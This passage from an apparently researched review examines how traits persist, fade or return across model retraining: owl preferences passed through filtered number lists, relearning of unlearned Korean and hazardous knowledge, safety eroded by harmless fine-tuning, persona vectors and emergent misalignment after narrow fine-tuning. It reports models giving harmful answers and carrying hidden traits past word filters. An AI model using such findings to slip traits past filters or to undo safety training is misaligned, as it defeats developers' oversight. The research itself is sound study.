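Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round prevented both the growth in right-leaning output and the loss of quality. In generation 10, only 41.9% of articles leaned right. Accumulating all earlier data worked about as well (42.7%). But real data prevent a trait from growing only if they lack that trait. A second experiment began with GPT-2 trained entirely on centrist articles. The centrist share of its output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. Keeping some of the original articles protected the quality of the writing but did not prevent the rise.

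That result suggests that a bias can grow without general collapse. In the published version of the study, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), bias also grew in simulations without sampling error, the main cause of collapse. The study's analysis of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons is weaker evidence. Weight changes in 3,243 neurons were associated with changes in bias, and those in 1,033 with changes in quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. The researchers interpret this small overlap as a sign of separate mechanisms, but two random groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons.

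In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 real biographies and then, for five rounds, on biographies it had written, continuing from the previous weights each time. They measured bias by comparing how well the model recognized the professions of men and women. After one round of training on its own text, the model's gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. By round five, the gap score was 19.4 and the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%.

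In that version, each biography began with the opening words of a real one. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round two and fell back to 13.5 by round five. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. A bias already in the base model can therefore start to grow before a model visibly breaks down, but it doesn't always keep growing.

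### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 questions and answers, with owls mentioned in every answer. They had this model continue 30,000 lists of random numbers and kept only the continuations that consisted of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining lists, used that copy to write the lists for the next one, and so on. They ran three of these lineages and asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

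The teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers, the first generation of students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

The students inherited no weights, and the filter removed every word in every generation, so the preference must have passed from one model to the next through the numbers alone, ten times. No reward favored owls, and the base model almost never chose them on its own. Copying from the data is the only one of the four possible causes of a lasting trait that fits these results. The preference can therefore be copied repeatedly, as a replicator must be, though it weakens a little with each copy.

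#### How fast the preference fades

The first step differs from the rest, because the teacher learned from sentences about owls and its student from numbers. The nine steps after it are all of the same kind. The average share of the owl rate that survives each of them is

(21.1/55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90.

The separate lineages had averages of 0.897, 0.879 and 0.916.

A constant retention rate of 0.90 fits the endpoints but not the generations between them. It would put generation 5 at about 36%, but retention averaged only 0.86 from generation 1 to generation 5, which puts generation 5 at about 30%. Retention then averaged 0.93 over the last five steps. The Beta-binomial model predicts a constant rate for a trait that the prior hardly favors, so either the model is too simple or chance has distorted the results. Each generation's rate is based on only 180 answers.

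There is little evidence that the decay slows because it has a floor. Vo and colleagues found that a curve with a floor fits slightly better than one without, but the fitted floor is 23%, and the lineages had already fallen below that by generation 10. The base model's own preferences couldn't produce such a floor either, since the base model never mentioned owls.

The preference may instead fade at different speeds on different questions. Suppose that 55% of the owl answers in generation 1 come from questions on which the preference shrinks by 30% per generation, and the other 45% from questions on which it shrinks by 2%. The overall rate would then be about 30% in generation 5 and 22% in generation 10, very close to the observed values, even though the preference shrinks at a constant rate within each group. The data weakly support this explanation. The number of questions that drew any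 owl answers fell from 15–18 to 6–9, roughly what we would expect if the preference faded at the same rate on every question, but the questions that still drew them kept more owl answers than a uniform rate predicts.

The 0.90 figure also describes these three lineages, not a typical teacher. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' number lists passed the filter. They trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

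#### A preference that doesn't show

The researchers also looked for the preference inside the models. They measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations of two teachers, averaged the two shifts, and calculated how far a student from the third lineage had moved in that direction. In generation 10, the students still had about 57% of their own teacher's shift, although they mentioned owls only about a fifth as often. A similar mismatch appeared in König and colleagues' experiments on refusal.

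Some of that 57% probably doesn't reflect the owl preference. In a fourth lineage, whose students never picked up the preference, the same measure was still 15% to 18% of the teacher's. Fine-tuning changes a model in several ways, and the students may have inherited some changes unrelated to the preference.

As in the experiments with wolves, the students' answers depended on the system prompt. The students had all trained with Qwen's default prompt. When the researchers left the prompt empty, the tenth generation did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. The teachers still mentioned owls at least 75% of the time with an empty prompt, so the test could detect the trait. Even so, the students' activations had moved toward their teachers' on every question.

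A further test suggests that the preference was still there. The researchers calculated the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the original Qwen, and added a strong version of it to the original's activations. The original then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even with an empty system prompt. The same procedure with models from lineages that had never acquired the preference produced no mentions of owls. A developer could run this test with only the student and its base model, without access to the teacher, but it would still be hard to know what to look for.

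### Different starting texts, similar results

In the owl lineages, a difference lasted. Guo and colleagues looked for the reverse, lineages that start out different and become alike. They began with 50,000 human-written passages. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations, and the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on them.

In a study of 50 grammatical constructions, the rarest lost variety fastest. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as "It was Anna who called", took about four generations on average to lose half their variety, while basic sentence patterns took nearly nine.

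Verbs also became more regular in all three languages tested. The share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Uncommon irregular verbs changed early. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" lasted until generation 10.

The way the models produced text is a likelier cause of the rising share of regular forms than a simple pull toward the base model's usual writing. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely tokens, which removes some rare forms in every generation. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raised the final share to 92%, and raising it to 1 lowered the share to 81%. A pull toward the base model's writing should have kept the share near its starting point, because LLaMA-2 learned from human text, in which about 61% of the tested English forms are regular.

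The most important comparison concerns *compositionality*, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. "Ana sent a letter to Tom" and "The boy threw a ball to his sister" both describe something going from one person to another, and they have the same structure. In highly compositional text, such matches are consistent. One set of lineages started from ordinary text, and another started from artificial text in which every verb was regular and every role had a fixed place in the sentence.

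| LLaMA-2 lineages | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificial, regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Compositionality rose and then fell in both cases. In Mistral, both kinds of starting text led to a score of 0.34.

The shrinking difference between lineages indicates an attractor, because the difference can disappear only if later models depend less and less on where their lineage began. Faithful copying would have preserved the difference, and so would a common problem that lowered every lineage by the same amount. The difference shrank by an average of about 16% per generation, somewhat faster than the owl preference did.

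However, both starting scores were above the final ones. An attractor should also pull low-scoring lineages up, but no lineage started below 0.31. The results would look much the same if text became less organized until it reached some minimum.

The lineages were still changing when the experiment stopped at generation 10. Guo and colleagues estimate that the changes slow by a constant proportion in each generation. If compositionality followed that estimate, it would fall by roughly another 0.1. The lineages may well end up close together, but not necessarily at 0.31.

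The attractor also depends on the whole process of writing, selecting and retraining, not only on the base model. When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that another model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions, compositionality in LLaMA-2 was 0.48 in generation 10. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, almost the same as keeping everything, so the score was higher because of the ratings rather than the smaller amount of data. Varying the temperature gave final scores between 0.24 and 0.37.

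The experiment had only five runs per condition and only two kinds of starting text to compare. The Mistral results are encouraging, but they come from the same researchers using the same procedure. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Deleting a trait partway through a lineage

None of these experiments directly tests whether a removed trait comes back. No published study appears to have filtered a visible trait out of the data partway through a series of retraining rounds and then continued retraining without the filter.

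The owl lineages come close to showing a trait come back, because a filter deleted all mention of owls in every generation. But the models' behavior showed the preference throughout, so the trait persisted rather than returned. Vo and colleagues propose a useful follow-up experiment that would continue a lineage from a model that no longer mentions owls and test whether its descendants do.

A theorem in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) covers a related case, in which a model trains each round on a mixture of real data and model outputs. If the real data always come from the same biased source, the model converges to that bias. If the real data gradually lose the bias, the model eventually loses it too, although no faster than the data do. A developer could therefore remove a bias from a lineage by removing it from the human text supplied to each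 round. The theorem does not apply to a lineage that receives no new human text, as in most of the experiments above.

The bliss lineages would suit the missing experiment because the trait holds steady with 1,000 answers per generation, which would make a change after deletion easy to see. Researchers could remove every mystical answer in cycle 5 and then stop filtering. If bliss came back, they could check a parallel lineage that had never learned it to see whether the base model tends to develop it anyway.

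### Why some traits grow and others fade

The amount of data in each generation explains much of the difference between traits that persist and traits that fade. In one of Vo and colleagues' failed lineages, the teacher wrote so many words among the numbers that only 444 of its 30,000 lists passed the filter, and its students hardly ever mentioned owls. To test whether the amount of data mattered, the researchers trained students on 444 lists from a successful teacher. These students did little better, with an owl rate of 3.9%, while a student trained on all of that teacher's nearly 20,000 usable lists reached 36.7% on the same questions.

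Whether a trait lasts depends on how much of the data reflects it, as with broad and conditional traits in a single round of distillation. Guo and colleagues' models lost rare constructions even with 50,000 passages per generation, while the owl preference, which slightly affects a great many lists, lasted with fewer examples.

More data can keep a trait at the parent model's level but doesn't make it grow. A trait grows only if something keeps strengthening it after the student has matched its parent. In continued preference training, the rejected answers do this. In GPT-2, always writing the likeliest phrase probably did. A filter that favors the trait would have the same effect.

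Hopelessness seems to be an exception to this rule, because it grew in restarted lineages without preference pairs or any filter. Repetition may have caused the growth. Once a model has written "I'm sorry", it becomes more likely to write it again in the same answer. Its answers can then be more hopeless than the examples it learned from, and the next model learns from those answers.

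## Return of removed behaviors and knowledge

Nobody seems to have removed a trait partway through a lineage and checked whether it returned, but many researchers have run a similar test on single models. They train a model to lose a skill, a fact or a bad habit, then train it further and check whether the lost behavior or knowledge comes back. The model keeps its weights throughout, as in a continued lineage. Of the four causes of a lasting trait, only leftover weights and the prior make a removed behavior hard to get rid of. With the other two, later examples or rewards teach the behavior again.

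### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods usually need a *forget set* of text that shows the unwanted capability and a *retain set* of text that shows what the model should keep. Lee and colleagues tested three common methods.

*Gradient difference* trains the model to predict the retain set well and the forget set badly. It minimizes

*L* = *L*(retain) − *L*(forget),

where each term on the right is the model's average error in predicting the next token. *Entropy maximization* makes the model as uncertain as possible about the forget set, by pushing it toward giving every token the same probability. *Representation misdirection* changes the model's activations instead of its outputs. On the forget set, training pushes the activations in certain layers toward a random direction. On the retain set, it keeps them close to what they were.

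All three methods make the model fail on the forget set, but nothing in them makes it more likely to lose the knowledge than to stop using it. A model that has learned Korean, for example, might lose the weights that store the language, or it might learn a small change that stops it from using those weights.

Relearning speed helps to show whether unlearning removed a capability or only suppressed it. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forgotten material and compares how fast it learns with a model that never had the capability, since any model will learn something from such training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on Llama 2 after unlearning facts about fictional authors. Models unlearned with three standard methods recovered the facts quickly. A newer method slowed the recovery but still did worse than retraining without the facts.

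Fast relearning suggests that a model still has the knowledge, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that models tend to need fewer examples to relearn something when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who retrains a model on articles after it unlearned from multiple-choice questions may therefore see slow relearning and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

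### Old weights and new weights with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment gives the clearest evidence about where a removed skill remains. They pretrained one model, the *oracle*, on a billion tokens of English, and a bilingual model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Both had 100 million parameters. After the bilingual model had learned to match the oracle's outputs, it still relearned Korean quickly.

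For comparison, the researchers trained a third model from random weights to match the oracle in the same way. They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the fastest relearning. The third model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the original model had learned all four operations and the oracle only addition and subtraction.

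The two students had the same architecture, teacher and training text, and their outputs were almost identical. Only their starting weights differed, so the old weights must have made one student learn faster. This is a sign that those weights still stored some of the removed knowledge. If models of this kind had a general tendency to pick up Korean or multiplication, the student with random weights should have learned them just as fast.

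### Distillation after unlearning

A developer who wants to remove a skill rarely has an oracle, meaning a model that never learned the skill, for a student to imitate. Lee and colleagues instead used a teacher that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They trained a student with random initial weights to match the teacher's full output probabilities. The student kept the wanted skills, and when retrained on the unwanted ones, it relearned them much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases, it was almost as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

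The result of distillation depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. After entropy maximization, the arithmetic teacher solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After representation misdirection, it solved 62% and 6.8%, respectively, and distillation worked less well.

This is compatible with subliminal learning, which is usually weak unless the student and teacher share a base model. A student with new random weights doesn't share its teacher's. A language is also far more complicated than a preference for owls, so a faint signal in the teacher's probabilities probably wouldn't be enough to teach it.

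Training from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them. The damaged weights are

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*)*θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*,

where *N* is a set of random weights like those at the start of pretraining, *α* sets how much of the old weights to replace, and *β* sets the size of the noise. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. The undamaged model then serves as the teacher and retrains the damaged one, usually until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills.

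More damage slows relearning but takes more computation to repair. An *α* of 0.2 was enough to slow the relearning of Korean noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation of training from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

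The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model about 20 times larger, on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

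Distillation into fresh weights can therefore end this kind of return, but only if those weights are randomly initialized. If each generation instead starts from a new copy of the base model, it lacks what earlier generations learned but keeps everything from pretraining, so any unwanted skill learned in pretraining returns in full at each restart.

### Facts that return after harmless training

The relearning data in the Korean experiment contained Korean, but other models regain forgotten facts after training on data that don't contain those facts, an effect called *benign relearning*. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that models recovered some knowledge of biosecurity after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text, and that the effect was stronger when the fine-tuning data overlapped more with the forgotten material.

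In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model relearns what it has forgotten depends more on the form of the sentences it is fine-tuned on than on their subject. They used a version of Llama 2 that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained questions about the same ten authors, such as where one of them was born, but none that asked for their names. The second contained questions that asked for the full names of other authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. On a similarity scale where identical sentences score 1, the second dataset scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions and the first scored 0.23.

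After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (training only to predict the forget set badly), training on the first dataset did not bring back any names, even after many steps and even though its questions contained the forgotten authors' names. Training on the second dataset brought names back after a few steps.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to stock phrases. The forgotten answers all began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase more than the name that followed. When the model relearned the phrase from questions about other authors, the name came back with it. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o rephrase the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. No names returned after 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions. The model also retained more information about the other authors.

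These names are very strong evidence of leftover weights. The people are invented, so a model is very unlikely to produce one of their names exactly without having learned it, and the second dataset didn't contain the names.

Yoon and colleagues also reexamined BLUR's results. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. Once they equalized the number of steps and took the best score from each run, data on the forgotten topic had little advantage. For knowledge about Harry Potter, even filler text ("Lorem ipsum") raised the score about as much as descriptions of the characters. This evidence is weaker than the result for names, because the score measured how many words an answer shared with the original model's answer. Unlearning can damage a model's ordinary phrasing, and fine-tuning that repairs the phrasing could raise the score without restoring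 any facts.

A good control would give the same harmless training to a model that never had the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison in another kind of system, knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts about people and things as lists of numbers. It also describes a similar problem in image generators, where fine-tuning on unrelated concepts can bring back an erased concept.

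### Elasticity

Skills and facts return because training hid them without erasing them. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a broader theory, in which a model tends to return to its pretrained behavior as a whole. They call this tendency *elasticity* and divide it into resistance and rebound. *Resistance* means a pretrained model is hard to move away from its original behavior. *Rebound* means the further alignment training (training to be safe and helpful) has moved a model, the faster it goes back when later training pushes the other way.

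Their explanation is the amount of data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, because better predictions allow the same text to be stored in fewer bits. Suppose dataset 1 is the pretraining text, dataset 2 is the much smaller alignment data, and dataset 3 is an even smaller set that disturbs the model. Let *k* be the size of dataset 1 divided by that of dataset 2, and let *l* be the size of dataset 3 divided by that of dataset 2. If *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then as dataset 3 grows,

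*dγ*₂/*dl* ≈ *k* × *dγ*₁/*dl*,

up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the disturbance should affect compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weak spring does almost all the stretching.

The proof assumes that a model perfectly learns the beginnings of texts up to a certain length and nothing past that point, and that a few texts are very common while most are rare. A more serious limitation is that the proof treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so their order makes no difference. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and one fine-tuning example can change the model far more than an average pretraining example.

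#### Ji and colleagues' experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. However, the two directions used different answers, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

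Researchers tested rebound by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

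A pull toward pretrained behavior could explain the faster fall, but it doesn't by itself explain why the models that started highest ended lowest. The second stage also trained the models directly on the opposite behavior, so this experiment can't separate a return to pretrained behavior from the effect of that training.

#### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned to misbehave lost most of the misbehavior after a few training steps on harmless data. Safe behavior also faded faster if the model had learned it from uniform examples, such as refusals that all followed one template, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Ji and colleagues' argument about data volume does not account for the diversity of the examples.

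Huang and colleagues derive a formula for these changes with two parts, a "rebound force" and a "driving force." In the simplest case, the two add up to

(*s* − *u*) · (*p* − *q*),

where *q* is the model's current probabilities for the next token and *p* is the training data's. The vectors *s* and *u* are the model's probabilities when its answer turns out to be safe and unsafe.

For example, suppose every safe answer begins with "Sorry" and every unsafe one with "Sure", and the new data contain equal numbers of each. The formula gives −0.8 for a model that starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time and −0.2 for one that does so 60% of the time. The safer model's log-odds therefore change faster at first, and both models approach starting with "Sorry" 50% of the time.

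In this calculation, the safer model changes faster only because it is further from the new data. The calculation doesn't involve pretraining, so a fast rebound doesn't prove that the model has a special tendency to return to its original behavior. Pretraining could still matter in the full formula, which includes a matrix for how much training on one answer changes the probabilities of others.

Huang and colleagues also taught models a behavior, reversed it, and then taught it again. The third stage began with models whose behavior had returned to about its original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster a model relearned the behavior, which elasticity doesn't explain. As with Korean, the weights had kept something that wasn't visible in the outputs. Even after harmless training had repaired a misbehaving model, a few steps of training on harmful data fully restored the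 misbehavior.

#### Harmless data that weaken safety

A better test of elasticity uses later data that don't teach the opposite behavior. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They compared randomly chosen examples with those that produced the largest gradients, which would change the weights most. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

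| Model | Before | Random examples | Largest gradients | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

Examples with large gradients also left the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with medium gradients did. In Qwen, the distance in output probabilities was 0.14 with large gradients, 0.15 with random examples and 0.18 with medium ones. No example taught the models to help with harmful requests, so this behavior more likely came from the base model's tendencies than from the examples.

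Much of the effect may come from the format of the answers. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, while the safety-trained models usually write at length. Learning to answer briefly could disrupt learned refusals even if training did not generally move the model back toward its pretrained state. The gradients of these examples pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained weights than those of other examples did, and only in some parts of the final layer.

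### Personas that form early in pretraining

If safety training leaves the base model's tendencies largely in place, they should be detectable inside the finished model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four of them (evil, flattery, rudeness and humor) in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its pretraining.

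They had each version continue stories about a character who showed the trait and about one who showed its opposite. They averaged the difference between the model's activations in the two cases to get a *persona vector*, a kind of steering vector. They added this vector to a model's activations and measured how much more strongly the model showed the trait.

Usable persona vectors first appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector was near its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector was still weak at the end. Vectors from early versions of the model also worked on the finished model, after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Their directions changed over time. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though two unrelated directions in a space this large would score close to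 zero. The pattern was similar in Apertus-8B, which had different pretraining data.

Fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly the model responded to the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the response to the rudeness vector, while the responses to the evil and flattery vectors weakened during DPO.

These results support the view that the prior is a source of bad behavior, because the base model had these directions before anyone fine-tuned it. They don't show that the behavior will return by itself, because the researchers had to add the vector, and a model can respond to a vector that nothing in ordinary use would activate. But if every generation in a lineage were trained from this base model, each would start with the directions again, however thoroughly earlier generations had learned to suppress them.

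### Emergent misalignment and its return

Narrow fine-tuning may be one way to activate such directions. A model fine-tuned to give bad financial advice can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. This broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning is called *emergent misalignment*. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) cites several studies that link it to internal features or directions that the model had before fine-tuning.

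#### Blocking the features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning from strengthening the features behind it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into tens of thousands of features. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 20 features that made the normal model misbehave when pushed one way and made a misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.

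They then fine-tuned the normal model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, minimizing

*L* = *L*(advice) + *λL*(block).

The second term is a penalty that stays at zero until training moves one of the 20 features in the harmful direction past its original level. After one pass through the data, the model gave harmful answers to general questions 40% of the time without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong one. The strong penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the 20 features mostly avoided this and still cut harmful answers from 38% to 3%.

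When the researchers continued training on the same advice, the misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It returned even when the later layers could not change, so the model had not simply learned to work around the block in those layers. The harmful answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's as the misaligned model wrote. The researchers then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could affect misalignment. Blocking these as well kept misalignment consistently lower.

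The best explanation for the misalignment's return is that every pass through the data trained the model on the same bad advice, and the model eventually learned another way to produce the same broad behavior. The prior may explain why other features were available, but the experiment doesn't show that misalignment would have returned once training on the bad advice stopped.

#### Repairs that look instant

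Other researchers had reported that a small amount of good data could reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples. In one setup, the model then stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice.

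Rao and colleagues later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the repaired model became misaligned again in the third stage. They conclude that length explains most of the apparent speed of the repair. Their evidence more clearly shows that length affects how long the repair lasts, because they still describe some realignment soon after matching the lengths. They don't establish why length matters. One possibility is that 40 long answers contain more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones.

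The result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a few steps of harmful training can undo a repair. In both studies, the misalignment returned because the researchers taught it again. Huang and colleagues' comparison shows that traces left in the weights sped up the relearning.

#### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

Epifano tested what developers should do when they find harmful examples before training. The dataset contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano either deleted some of the bad examples or replaced their answers with correct ones, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the result. When trained on the unchanged data, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 28.5% of the time.

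| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the other two are less likely to be. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples also worked better than deleting them, by 5.1 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice.

Part of the advantage of correcting bad advice over deleting it comes from the design of the experiment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so deleting some examples meant repeating others. With half of the bad advice deleted, the model trained on about 4,600 bad examples, counting repeats, compared with 3,400 when half was corrected. This can't be the whole explanation, because with a quarter corrected, the model trained on about 5,100 bad examples, more than with half deleted, and still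 misbehaved less (19.5% compared with 26.3%).

The content of the replacements probably matters most. When Epifano reworded the bad answers but kept the bad advice, the rate stayed at about 29.6%. It fell to 23.1% when Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to other medical questions. The bad examples that remain after deletion still shape the model's behavior, but correct answers counteract them.

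This contrast also appears outside emergent misalignment. Epifano describes work by Engels and Nanda on a Gemini model that had acquired traits through supervised fine-tuning. For two of three traits, replacing some answers with answers from another teacher removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. In a separate study of OLMo 3, Dohun Lee and others found that removing the training documents that seemed most responsible for a behavior usually worked no better than removing random ones. They suggest that training had brought out these behaviors rather than taught them, which would make the prior the main cause. Many documents may instead have each contributed a little, as with the number lists that carry a preference for owls.

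Epifano also tried to repair models that had learned the bad advice. A short round of training on corrected answers cut the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well (2.5%). The same number of training steps on ordinary chats cut it only to 14.9%. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training, or whether the misalignment still appears when a prompt resembles the bad medical advice. The second test matters because the model trained on poisoned recipes misbehaved only when a question involved the sea.

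### Sorting the results by cause

In these experiments, "return" refers to quite different events. The table lists what the model trained on just before the behavior came back and the cause that the evidence best supports.

| What came back | Training just before | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, multiplication and division | The forgotten material | Leftover weights, which made relearning faster |
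| Names of invented authors | Similar questions about other authors | Leftover weights |
| A behavior taught, reversed and taught again | The original examples | Renewed teaching, sped up by leftover weights |
| Unsafe answers in Ji and colleagues' rebound test | Unsafe examples | Renewed teaching, perhaps with help from the prior |
| Harmful answers after training on Dolly | Ordinary instructions | Probably the prior |
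| Evil or flattering personas | None, because the researchers added a vector | The prior, but no evidence of return without the vector |
| Misalignment despite blocked features | The same bad advice | Renewed teaching |
| Misalignment after a repair | Risky advice again | Renewed teaching, probably sped up by leftover weights |

The table omits misalignment that remains after a developer deletes some of the bad advice, because that misalignment never went away. The model was still learning it from the other bad examples.

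The Dolly result is the hardest to classify because the base model's willingness to answer harmful requests is part of its prior, but the safety-trained model also inherited the weights that produce it. Starting again from the same base model would restore that willingness, so this test can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the inherited weights. A more informative experiment would take two base models, one pretrained with harmful text and one without, give them the same safety training, and then fine-tune both on Dolly. If only the first model became unsafe, the behavior would depend on what it had learned from that text. If both did, the cause would be something they share, such as a general readiness to follow instructions.

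## Recurring habits in deployed models

No company appears to have published an experiment like that on a commercial model, training one version with the suspect data and another without it. The public evidence consists of developers' accounts of particular problems, outside measurements and users' reports. This evidence can show that a habit came back, and sometimes how it spread, but not what the newer model would have done without the inherited data.

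### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI, this did not look especially alarming at the time.

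Goblin mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. OpenAI took this as evidence that the rise did not come from a general internet trend, which should have affected all responses more evenly.

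The system prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI took answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and compared those with creature words to those without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. We would expect this if training had raised the word's score in general, because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context. For example, the rate might triple from 78 to 234 in 10,000 with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 3 in 10,000 without it.

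The habit could then pass to later models through a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often during training. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely even where no reward favors them. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

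The prior probably helped too, because programmers have long joked about imaginary creatures. A commenter on the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects the characters a user types.

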